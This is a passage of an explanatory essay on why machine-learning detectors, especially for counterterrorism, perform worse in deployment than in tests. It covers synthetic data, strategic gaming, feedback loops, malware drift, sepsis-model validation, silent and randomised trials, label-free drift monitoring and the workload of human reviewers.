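If real examples are scarce, developers can manufacture some. A common technique takes two known targets with features $x_i$ and $x_j$ and creates a new one somewhere on the line between them:

$$x_{new} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

Generating artificial training examples from recorded events can make a detector less dependent on the exact details of ten cases. But each new example lies between old ones, so the technique cannot produce an event more extreme than those on record, let alone a new kind of event.

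Weather researchers are better placed to study events without precedent because they have models of how storms develop. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to the atmospheric conditions before Fiona that would have turned it towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The simulated storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. If the weather model is right, such a storm could have occurred.

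A purely learned model may also be able to go beyond its training data. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that generative models had not yet produced physically realistic extremes beyond their training sets. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that such models can. They trained a model on rainfall over south-east Texas after removing the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the opening hours of each removed storm, set it to produce an extreme storm, and generated 32 versions. For a typical storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity.

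This task was easier than the one FourCastNet failed, because the input included an instruction to make an extreme storm. Tsao and colleagues also defined "extreme" by duration and intensity together, so the training data could still include storms that were as long or as intense as the missing ones, but not both. They advise engineers to use the generated storms as scenarios for testing flood defences and not as extra years of data, since they do not show how often real storms occur.

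For terrorism, the value of synthetic data depends on the task. A developer can place a picture of a gun in thousands of camera scenes, because the way a gun looks from different angles and in different light is well understood. Developers can also use staged footage. After Christchurch, Facebook arranged to get video from police firearms training in Britain and the United States, to train its software to recognize shootings filmed from the shooter's viewpoint. But nobody has a comparable theory of how a person becomes a terrorist. Someone who invents 10,000 profiles of future attackers has to assume which traits they have, and a detector trained on the profiles will learn those assumptions. Testing it on more profiles from the same source would not reveal whether the assumptions are wrong.

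### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection needs no examples of what it is meant to find. The software learns what ordinary cases look like, estimates how probable each new case is, and flags those below a threshold. In principle, this could catch a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

It works when ordinary cases are all much alike and anything else deserves a look, as with the vibration of a turbine or movement in a locked building at night. People are not much alike. Suppose an agency records 1,000 independent facts about everyone, and for each fact one person in 1,000 has an unusual value. The share of people who are unusual in at least one respect is

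$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If the agency flagged only the most unusual person in every thousand, it would flag 100,000 people in Sageman's country of 100 million. If all three new terrorists were among them, about one flag in 33,000 would be correct. But the agency might well miss the terrorists, because a man who works, shops and phones his mother while planning an attack looks ordinary in most of the records it keeps. The Christchurch video might not have stood out either, given how many people stream shooting games.

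Without known targets, the agency also cannot measure how many the software misses. It can test the software on past attacks, but those are now known, and the agency bought the software to find unknown kinds.

An unusual input can still be a useful warning that a model's answer is unreliable, and a system can then hand the case to a person. For the restricted version of FourCastNet, a simple check would flag pressure in the tropics below 988 hPa, lower than anything there in the training data. A forecaster would then know to distrust the model's prediction that the storm was about to weaken. But a day earlier, the storm's pressure was still within the range of the training data, so the check would not have flagged it and the forecast would still have missed the Category 5 storm.

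## Behaviour that changes in response to detection

The people a counterterrorism agency looks for may find out that it is looking, and some of them will then act differently. Hurricanes do not respond to forecasts, and neither do earthquakes, which JASON compared with terrorist attacks. The agency's decisions also affect its records, because it learns most about the people and places it chooses to search. Either effect can make a detector fail in real-world use even if it passed a fair held-out test.

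### A rule and the people it judges

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the first effect as a game. A designer publishes a rule $f$ that accepts a person (+1) or rejects them (−1). The person, who has features $x$, can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and picks whatever maximises

$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person will change their features if they can reach an accepted set by giving up less than 2. The designer wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

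Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils by counting books, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 children apply, their homes have between 0 and 200 books, evenly spread, and the 500 children with more than 100 books are the ones who will do well. On past records, the rule "admit above 100" is right every time. Now suppose parents will buy up to 40 books to get a child admitted. The rule then also admits the 200 children from homes with 60 to 100 books, and its accuracy falls to 80%.

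The school can anticipate this and set the threshold at 140. Only families that already had more than 100 books will find it worth reaching, so accuracy returns to 100%. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule whenever the cost is "separable" (roughly, the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones). For general costs, they show that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) adds that a type of rule that can ordinarily be learned from examples can become unlearnable once people respond to it, even when the costs are very simple.

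Under the higher threshold, parents of deserving children with 100 to 140 books at home have to buy 20 more on average to get them a place. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to people who ought to be accepted the "social burden", which here is eight books per deserving child. Raising the threshold also works only if families face similar costs. If half the families can't afford any extra books, the school makes 100 mistakes at every threshold from 100 to 140. Within that range, a higher threshold keeps out some richer children who would have been wrongly admitted, but it wrongly rejects an equal number of poorer children.

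In counterterrorism, the difference between those who respond and those who don't is likely to be even greater, because most harmless people don't know that a detector is scoring them. Suppose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless people and one centred on 3 for targets, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 gives a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If every target lowers their score by one point, sensitivity drops to 50%. The agency can restore it to 84% by lowering the threshold to 1, but this raises the false-positive rate to 16%, producing seven times as many false alarms. This is also a concept shift, since a score just under the old threshold is now more likely to belong to a target than before.

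Agencies don't publish their rules, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They accept that some rules may only work well in secret. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to alter their reviews. This is evidence about the algorithm, but the gaming was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers react.

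### What followed the metal detectors

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effects using quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model relates the count of each kind of attack to recent counts of every kind, and estimates how the counts shifted when a policy began. Hijackings fell after the detectors were installed, but kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

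The best available estimate of the size of the effect comes from a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of five studies of airport security, summarised by CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 6.8, but the change in the total was not statistically significant. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's research, reports a one-to-one substitution that left the number of incidents unchanged. The pooled result is consistent with that, but also with a modest net rise or fall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they probably count many of the same attacks and are not independent of each other. Other things also changed in those years, such as Cuba making hijacking a crime.

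Substitution can leave people worse off even if the number of attacks stays the same. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorists in the 1970s switched from hijackings mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties. Attacks can also move abroad. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) notes that no transnational attack took place on American soil in 2000, but there were 200 attacks on American interests abroad. Nobody knows how many of those attackers would otherwise have gone to the United States.

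The metal detectors could have kept finding metal as well as they did in the factory even as terrorists switched to other kinds of attack. A test of a detector measures how well it finds weapons at the gate, but the government that pays for it presumably wants fewer attacks. Substitution also makes forecasts less accurate. A model trained on the attacks of 1968 to 1972 would have kept predicting hijackings just as terrorists were turning to other methods.

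### Malware detectors on later samples

Terrorist attacks are too few to show month by month how quickly a detector goes out of date. Malicious software is much more common, and its developers also have a reason to change it once detectors catch it. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested detectors with published scores as high as 0.99 on a collection of 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious, which is close to most estimates of the real proportion.

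Those scores are $F_1$ scores, which combine precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}.$$

Pendlebury and colleagues scored two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, under several conditions. The percentages in the table apply to both the training and the test data:

| How they split the apps | Share malicious | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
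| At random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The first row resembles the test that produced MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99, and the last row shows results under realistic conditions. A third detector, based on deep learning, scored 0.64 under those conditions.

In the third row, the high base rate hides the harm done by time. When 90% of the apps are malicious, a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 1, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.95, slightly higher than DREBIN's 0.94. When 10% are malicious, flagging every app gives an $F_1$ of only 0.18, and the harm becomes visible.

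A random split overstates these detectors' accuracy because malware comes in families of near-copies, which end up in both the training and test sets, while in deployment new families keep appearing. Pendlebury and colleagues also found that some earlier tests had taken harmless and malicious apps from different years, so a detector could score well by inferring an app's age from the Android functions it used.

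The ranking of the detectors also changed. MaMaDroid had the best published score but came last in the realistic test. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, but worse over the full two years. The straight-line relationship that Miller and colleagues found for many image classifiers would have predicted these results poorly.

Malware authors can't be blamed for the whole decline, because harmless apps and Android itself also changed between 2014 and 2016, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The test was also somewhat easy, because it left out the roughly 13% of apps that only a few antivirus programs had flagged. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), finds that even detectors retrained on newer samples may not perform consistently over time.

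More recent work on computer security suggests that the wider problem persists. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) compares studies of software that detects network intrusions. In one study, a random forest performed best, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for neural networks. In two others, different kinds of neural network performed best. Le thinks differences in test design are the most likely explanation, and concludes that benchmark accuracy is not a stable estimate of performance in a real organisation. This conclusion comes from a review of the literature, not a new measurement, but it fits what happened to the malware detectors.

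### When searches produce the training data

Suppose two districts have the same number of weapons offences, and each patrol finds the same number of them in either district. By chance, the police start with 60 recorded offences in the first district and 40 in the second. If they send patrols in proportion to the records, the patrols will find offences in the ratio 60 to 40. Next year's data will then appear to confirm this year's, and the imbalance will persist for as long as the police allocate patrols this way.

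The distortion grows if the police concentrate on the apparent hot spot. For example, if they assign patrols in proportion to the square of recorded offences, the first district's share of the records rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A model trained on those records would forecast that nearly all of next year's cases will come from the first district. It would score very well, because the police would use its forecast to decide where to look.

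The New York stop-and-search records that Koh and colleagues used show the first step of such a loop. They include the result of every stop but no information about weapons carried by people whom officers did not stop. If police stopped 50,000 people from one group and found weapons on 2% of them, and stopped 5,000 from another and found weapons on 10%, they would record 1,000 finds in the first group and 500 in the second. This fivefold gap in success rates is like the one between White and Black people in the New York records. Police guided by a model trained on the number of finds would return to the first group, even though a search there is a fifth as likely to succeed. The New York data do not cover policing guided by a model's predictions, so they show how the bias could enter the records but not how fast it would grow.

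Successful prevention distorts the data used to test and retrain a model. Suppose a model correctly warns of ten attacks and the police stop eight of them while the plotters are still buying supplies. The Global Terrorism Database does not count such plots, so it would record only two attacks, and the model's measured precision would be 20% instead of 100%. A new model trained on that record would learn to treat the patterns behind the other eight warnings as harmless.

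Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, argues against using algorithms to predict terrorism, partly because of feedback. He describes "self-reinforcing, corrupting recursive effects", which arise because the software doesn't model how its own learning changes the data it receives next. He concludes from these effects, the rarity of targets and the consequences of errors that such algorithms don't work and are risky to use.

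Munk criticises only the search for suspicious patterns across a population. In a passage that Pohjonen quotes in *‘Terrorism Informatics’ Part IV*, he distinguishes this from tracing a known suspect's contacts, which he regards as ordinary police work in digital form. Pohjonen adds that people can reflect on the rules applied to them and adapt, as Islamic State did when it moved to other platforms after crackdowns on public social media.

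The feedback argument is a sound warning, but Munk's article is a literature review and does not measure the effect in a working counterterrorism system. An agency can avoid the effect by recording why it searched each person, counting the searches that found nothing, and comparing success rates instead of totals. In the New York example, comparing rates would reverse the model's advice. Munk's figure of 100,000 false positives would also be far lower for a short list of suspects.

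### Deterrence and random checks

Defenders of detection can reply that it is often meant to change behaviour. Someone who gives up on an attack because of the security never appears in the detector's results, so counting only the people it catches undervalues it. The strategic model also allows for this. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes the link to malicious software from a message has lost the reason for sending it. When a detector relies on a feature that is part of the harm itself, changing that feature to evade detection means doing less harm. The number of weapons carried onto a plane is such a feature, but a pattern of phone calls usually isn't.

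Substitution isn't certain either. Hsu and Apel (2015) argue in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, drawing on crime prevention research, that displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the features of the incidents. Protecting one target is often followed by less crime at others nearby, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The evidence from airports is less encouraging, but it covers one measure from fifty years ago, and there is little other evidence. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counterterrorism strategies, reports almost no high-quality evaluations.

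Checking some cases at random, whatever their score, helps with both problems. If an agency checks 2% of the people its detector does not flag, nobody can reduce their chance of a check below 2% by changing their features. In the bell-curve example, this would raise the share of targets checked only from 50% to 51%, so most of the benefit has to come from deterrence. A group willing to lose some of its members may not be deterred by a 2% risk.

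Random checks are more useful as a source of data. If the police chose between the two districts by coin toss for a tenth of their patrols, those patrols would find about as many offences in one district as in the other, showing that the 96% came from where officers had been looking. A platform can do the same with posts. At the rate Chen and colleagues found on Parler, 10,000 randomly chosen posts would include about 156 violent threats, enough for a fair estimate of how many the detector misses. The method fails for the rarest targets. At Sageman's figure of three new terrorists a year, an agency that investigated a million randomly chosen people annually in a country of 100 million would expect to find one every 33 years.

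## Ways to narrow the gap, and how well they work

Random checks help once a detector is in use. Before that, developers have several chances to discover that a laboratory score is misleading, starting with how they split their data. Most of the good evidence about these remedies comes from hospitals, which use many detectors and usually find out which patients were ill.

### Splits by time and place

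The easiest remedy is to stop splitting the data at random. Developers can instead set aside for testing everything after a certain date, everything from one hospital or platform, or everything that one person said. Near-copies then mostly stay on the same side of the split, and a cue that works in only one place no longer raises the score. With a realistic share of malware, the malware detectors scored far lower when the data was split by date than when it was split at random.

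One withheld place may be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to withhold each place in turn. Suppose a detector finds 90%, 85%, 88% and 60% of the extremist posts on four platforms, each time after training on the other three. The average is 81%, but a company planning to use it on a new platform should plan for the possibility of 60%.

These splits work only if every place supplies both kinds of case. In the COVID-19 datasets that took each class from a different source, withholding either source would have removed a whole class. A withheld place also needs enough targets. Chen and colleagues' collection has only 12 violent posts from Reddit, and a detector that found nine of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 43% to 95%. A split by date tests only for the kinds of change that have already happened.

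### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

No matter how developers split their own dataset, every part reflects the same decisions about which cases to include and how to label them. External validation often uses labels someone else chose, so it can expose bad labels and shortcuts as well as distribution shift.

The best-known example is a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital got 0.63 when they tested the model on their own patients, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

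The study, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It detected 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so only about one alert in 38 might have helped the patient.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and the hospital's probably comes from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, much as the skin-cancer detector used the doctors' ink. The Michigan team used a clinical definition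 and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, but he did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget reports that a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 0.65, with no tool averaging more than 0.79.

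Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
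| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision over the whole stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right. The old model, which kept running in the background, scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new model did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. It is hard to say which change helped most, because Epic replaced the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method, and each site also adjusted the model to its own past patients.

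As the last row of the table shows, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores before then. At Michigan, the model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all cases. The measured accuracy may also be slightly inflated, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely.

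These thresholds show the risk of buying a detector with its settings already chosen. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer alerts, but its sensitivity would have been below 60%. Failure at a new site isn't inevitable, though. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's hospitals in the emergency departments of a community health system, where its AUROC was above 0.9 at all four sites. An external validation only measures performance at the sites tested, so these results don't guarantee that the model would work as well at a fifth.

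A counterterrorism agency could ask an allied agency to run the same kind of test, but the two would need comparable labels. If both took their labels from watchlists, good agreement might only mean that they compile watchlists in the same way.

### Silent running

Past records may be tidier than live data, which can arrive late, in a new format or not at all. *STEP* (2026) defines a silent trial as one in which a finished system scores live cases in its intended setting, but decision-makers cannot see the scores. Such a trial can reveal a distribution shift or a broken data feed before a wrong answer does harm.

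*The silent trial* describes a model that looks for kidney blockages in infants. Its AUROC had been 0.90, but in the silent trial it was 0.50, the same as guessing. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was blocked, and to a change in image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

A silent run can also confirm a laboratory result, even for predictions about people's lives. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports on a model that listed the 100 people it ranked as most likely to become homeless within a year. Officials did not use the list when deciding who got help with rent. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the precision of about 20% the researchers expected. With only 100 people, the true figure could be anywhere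 from about 14% to 31%. Twelve people on the list received help with rent anyway, and if it kept some of them housed, the 22% slightly understates the model's precision.

An agency would struggle to copy this with a list of possible terrorists. It would have to wait for attacks, which are very rare, and if the list included a future attacker, nobody could defend leaving him alone for the sake of the test. Once the agency intervenes, it may never learn whether he would have attacked. It could check instead whether ordinary investigations later reach the same people, but that only measures how well the list agrees with investigators. The method suits posts and camera images better, because a person can label them soon afterwards.

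Silent trials are uncommon even in medicine. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 in publications from 2015 to 2025, and their researchers varied widely in how they used the term and described their methods.

### A controlled trial in Swedish breast screening

A controlled trial can show what people will do with a system's scores, which a silent trial cannot because nobody sees them. It randomly selects which cases get the new system. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each X-ray. In the AI group, software scored the images, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

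The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
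| Cancers found later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of the last one, were the main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that standard. ecancer reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%, so the trial does not establish a reduction.

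The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been noticed within two years. Some may have become dangerous later, and finding them early would be a benefit, while others might never have done any harm. The trial does show that radiologists with AI did at least about as well as pairs without it, and an earlier analysis found that they had 44% less reading to do.

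The detector in this trial worked outside the laboratory. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The trial used one brand of software and one type of X-ray machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, but studies elsewhere also found higher detection with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark, though neither comparison was a randomised trial.

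Breast screening has several advantages that the search for terrorists lacks. About one woman in 137 in the trial had cancer, whereas Sageman's rate of three new terrorists a year per 100 million people is about one in 33 million. Staff take the X-rays in a standard way, but an agency's records change whenever people change their phones or habits. A biopsy can check a positive result, and two years of follow-up reveal many of the cancers that were missed. Tumours also don't adapt to avoid detection by the software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly expects, as a rule of thumb, that machine learning will do best with a steady supply of new data and no single high-stakes decision, and worst when people have a reason to defeat it.

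Finding violent posts is a more promising subject for a trial. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, 106,000 random posts from Parler would include about 1,650 violent threats, and the same number from Reddit would include about 127. Reviewers could label them within days.

### Monitoring without labels

A detector that passes a trial can still get worse later. Developers can notice this by regularly comparing its answers with the correct ones, but in many settings they learn the correct answers late or never. They therefore often monitor the inputs instead and raise an alarm when these change.

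A change in the inputs does not always make a detector worse. The hypothetical face-recognition system at the station made most of its errors at night, so if the police stopped using the cameras after dark, the inputs would change but the error rate would fall. If every change set off an alarm, people would soon ignore the alarms.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that tries to react only to harmful changes. It relies on the idea that alternative versions of a detector, all compatible with what it learned in training, tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree where the detector is likely to be wrong. The method has three steps:

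1. **Training.** The last layer of the network produces a bell curve of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The detector's official answer uses the average, while random draws from the curves give alternative answers.
2. **Calibration.** The software takes a batch of $m$ familiar cases that it did not train on and draws $K$ sets of alternative answers. For each set $k$, it computes the share that differ from the official answers:

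$$d_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \ne \bar{y}_i\}.$$

Here $\bar{y}_i$ is the official answer for case $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the alternative one. The software records the largest of these shares, $\phi = \max_k d_k$, and repeats the process with many batches to establish which values of $\phi$ are normal.

3. **Deployment.** It computes $\phi$ in the same way for a batch of new cases, which need no labels, and raises an alarm if the result is higher than a chosen proportion of the calibration values, such as 90%.

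Suppose nine out of ten familiar batches of 50 posts have a $\phi$ below 14%. If one set of alternative answers differs from the official ones on ten of 50 new posts, $\phi$ is at least 20% and the alarm goes off.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models worse, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. On average, it detected the problem in the following shares of tests:

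| Shift | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| The rebuilt CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results are impressive for tumour slides but unreliable for heart disease, where the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, did better on the heart and CIFAR-10 data at that size, detecting 82% and 83%, but it has to fine-tune a model while monitoring and needs the original training data, which privacy rules might forbid an agency to keep. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also fairly high, since somebody who checks one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

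To see whether D3M ignores harmless changes, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths, then ran it on later records. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with more and more patients of other ages. Performance fell, and D3M raised more alarms.

Even a reliable alarm does not identify what went wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. The data show a sudden drop in listening. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a database fault may have replaced some customers' activity with zeros, and they are no more likely to cancel than before. The model receives the same inputs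 either way, but it may need retraining in the first case, while in the second the database needs fixing.

This ambiguity also undermines attempts to estimate the current error rate. A common method reweights old labelled cases to match the new inputs:

$$\hat{R}_{te}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p^{te}(x_i)}{p^{tr}(x_i)}\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

One method estimates a model's performance on new data by reweighting old data, so if night images become ten times as common, each old night image counts ten times as much. This is correct in a covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same. In Leest and colleagues' simulation of a real drop in listening, the method's estimate of the $F_1$ score was off by only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When they simulated a database fault, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no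 change. A sudden drop in the phone calls shown in a police database could likewise reflect a real change, such as suspects moving to another app, or a data fault, such as a phone company changing its file format.

Shortcuts can defeat D3M as well. The invented video detector that relied on an archive's logo would probably classify every new video as harmless with great confidence. Its alternative answers would come from the same learned features, so they would probably match, and D3M might not raise an alarm. D3M would also miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so somebody still has to label a random sample now and then. It is unclear how many organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

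### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

D3M checks cases in batches, but a system can also check each case individually and withhold an answer when the case looks unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues explain how this works for self-driving cars. Developers first define the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim it is safe. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside this domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be nearly absent from the training data. A good check for unfamiliar inputs might catch both. It is less likely to catch a sign that was in the training data but the model failed to learn, because nothing about the image is unusual.

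Individual checks can also produce too many warnings. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor to use the internal activity of their robot's control model to recognise when the robot was about to fail. Its AUROC was 0.972 on attempts with part of the camera image covered, but this probably overstates its performance because the training and test attempts began from the same positions. When the camera image was shifted instead, the AUROC dropped to 0.689. On unaltered images, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt, although the robot completed most attempts. Because the monitor checks every step, even a low rate of false warnings per step adds up over an attempt.

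Abstention means handing a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a detector makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and abstains on the 1,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 300 of the errors. The error rate among the other 9,000 falls from 5% to 2.2%. Abstention helps only if the model's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong, so it would remove few of the logo detector's errors, which would be made with high confidence.

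The threshold for abstaining also has to be set for each site. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that hospitals cannot simply copy one another's thresholds, and that a successful test on past cases does not replace monitoring errors after launch. Someone must also be available to handle the cases the model declines to judge. In the Thai eye clinics, abstention protected the model's accuracy, but patients had to make extra journeys.

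### The people who read the alerts

Human review is the last safeguard, and it can catch errors from any of these causes if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. The working time it needs is easy to calculate. With $N$ cases, a base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ and $t$ hours per flag, it is

$$H = N\,[s\pi + f(1-\pi)]\,t.$$

If one in 100,000 posts is extremist and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each flagged post, the hypothetical detector of extremist posts creates about 1,700 hours of reading for every 10 million posts. A platform that receives 10 million posts a day would need roughly 280 reviewers, each reading for six hours a day. If each flagged post took two minutes because it contained a video or the reviewer needed some context, the platform would need about 1,100.

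A company that can afford only 50 reviewers has 300 hours of review time a day, enough for 36,000 flags at 30 seconds each. Regardless of the threshold the laboratory recommended, the company must then raise it until the detector flags no more than 0.36% of posts, and accept the resulting loss of sensitivity.

The reviewers' accuracy is harder to guarantee. Each would read 720 posts a day and see a real extremist post about once every three days. A reviewer who dismissed every post unread would be right 99.95% of the time, so a manager who checked only the share of correct decisions would not notice. Planting known extremist posts in the queue would reveal the problem.

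Hospitals face a milder version of this problem. With Epic's newer sepsis model, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues calculate that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but precision would stay low. These figures measure the burden on staff, not how often they ignore alerts. To measure that, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes comparing the time of each alert with what clinicians did next and how often they overrode alerts.

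Reviewers can also trust a system too much. A radiologist who relied too heavily on low risk scores would miss cancers, and some of those would appear later as interval cancers. MASAI found no sign of an increase in interval cancers, which is some indirect evidence against over-reliance. But these radiologists were experienced and knew how to interpret the images. An analyst who receives a name and a high score has much less to check the score against, and may find it safer to pass the name on than to explain later why he dismissed it.

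An agency could test for both problems by giving all its reviewers the same mixture of closed cases and hiding the scores from a random half of them. If the reviewers who see the scores confirm more of the high-scoring innocent people as targets than the others do, they trust the system too much. If they are no better than the others at picking out the real targets, the scores add nothing to their judgment.

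## What laws and official guidance require of testing

Developers and agencies can skip all of these checks if no rule or contract requires them. In the European Union, the AI Act will require some of them for certain detectors. The Act calls whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use the provider, and whoever uses it the deployer. A police force that buys a face-recognition system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

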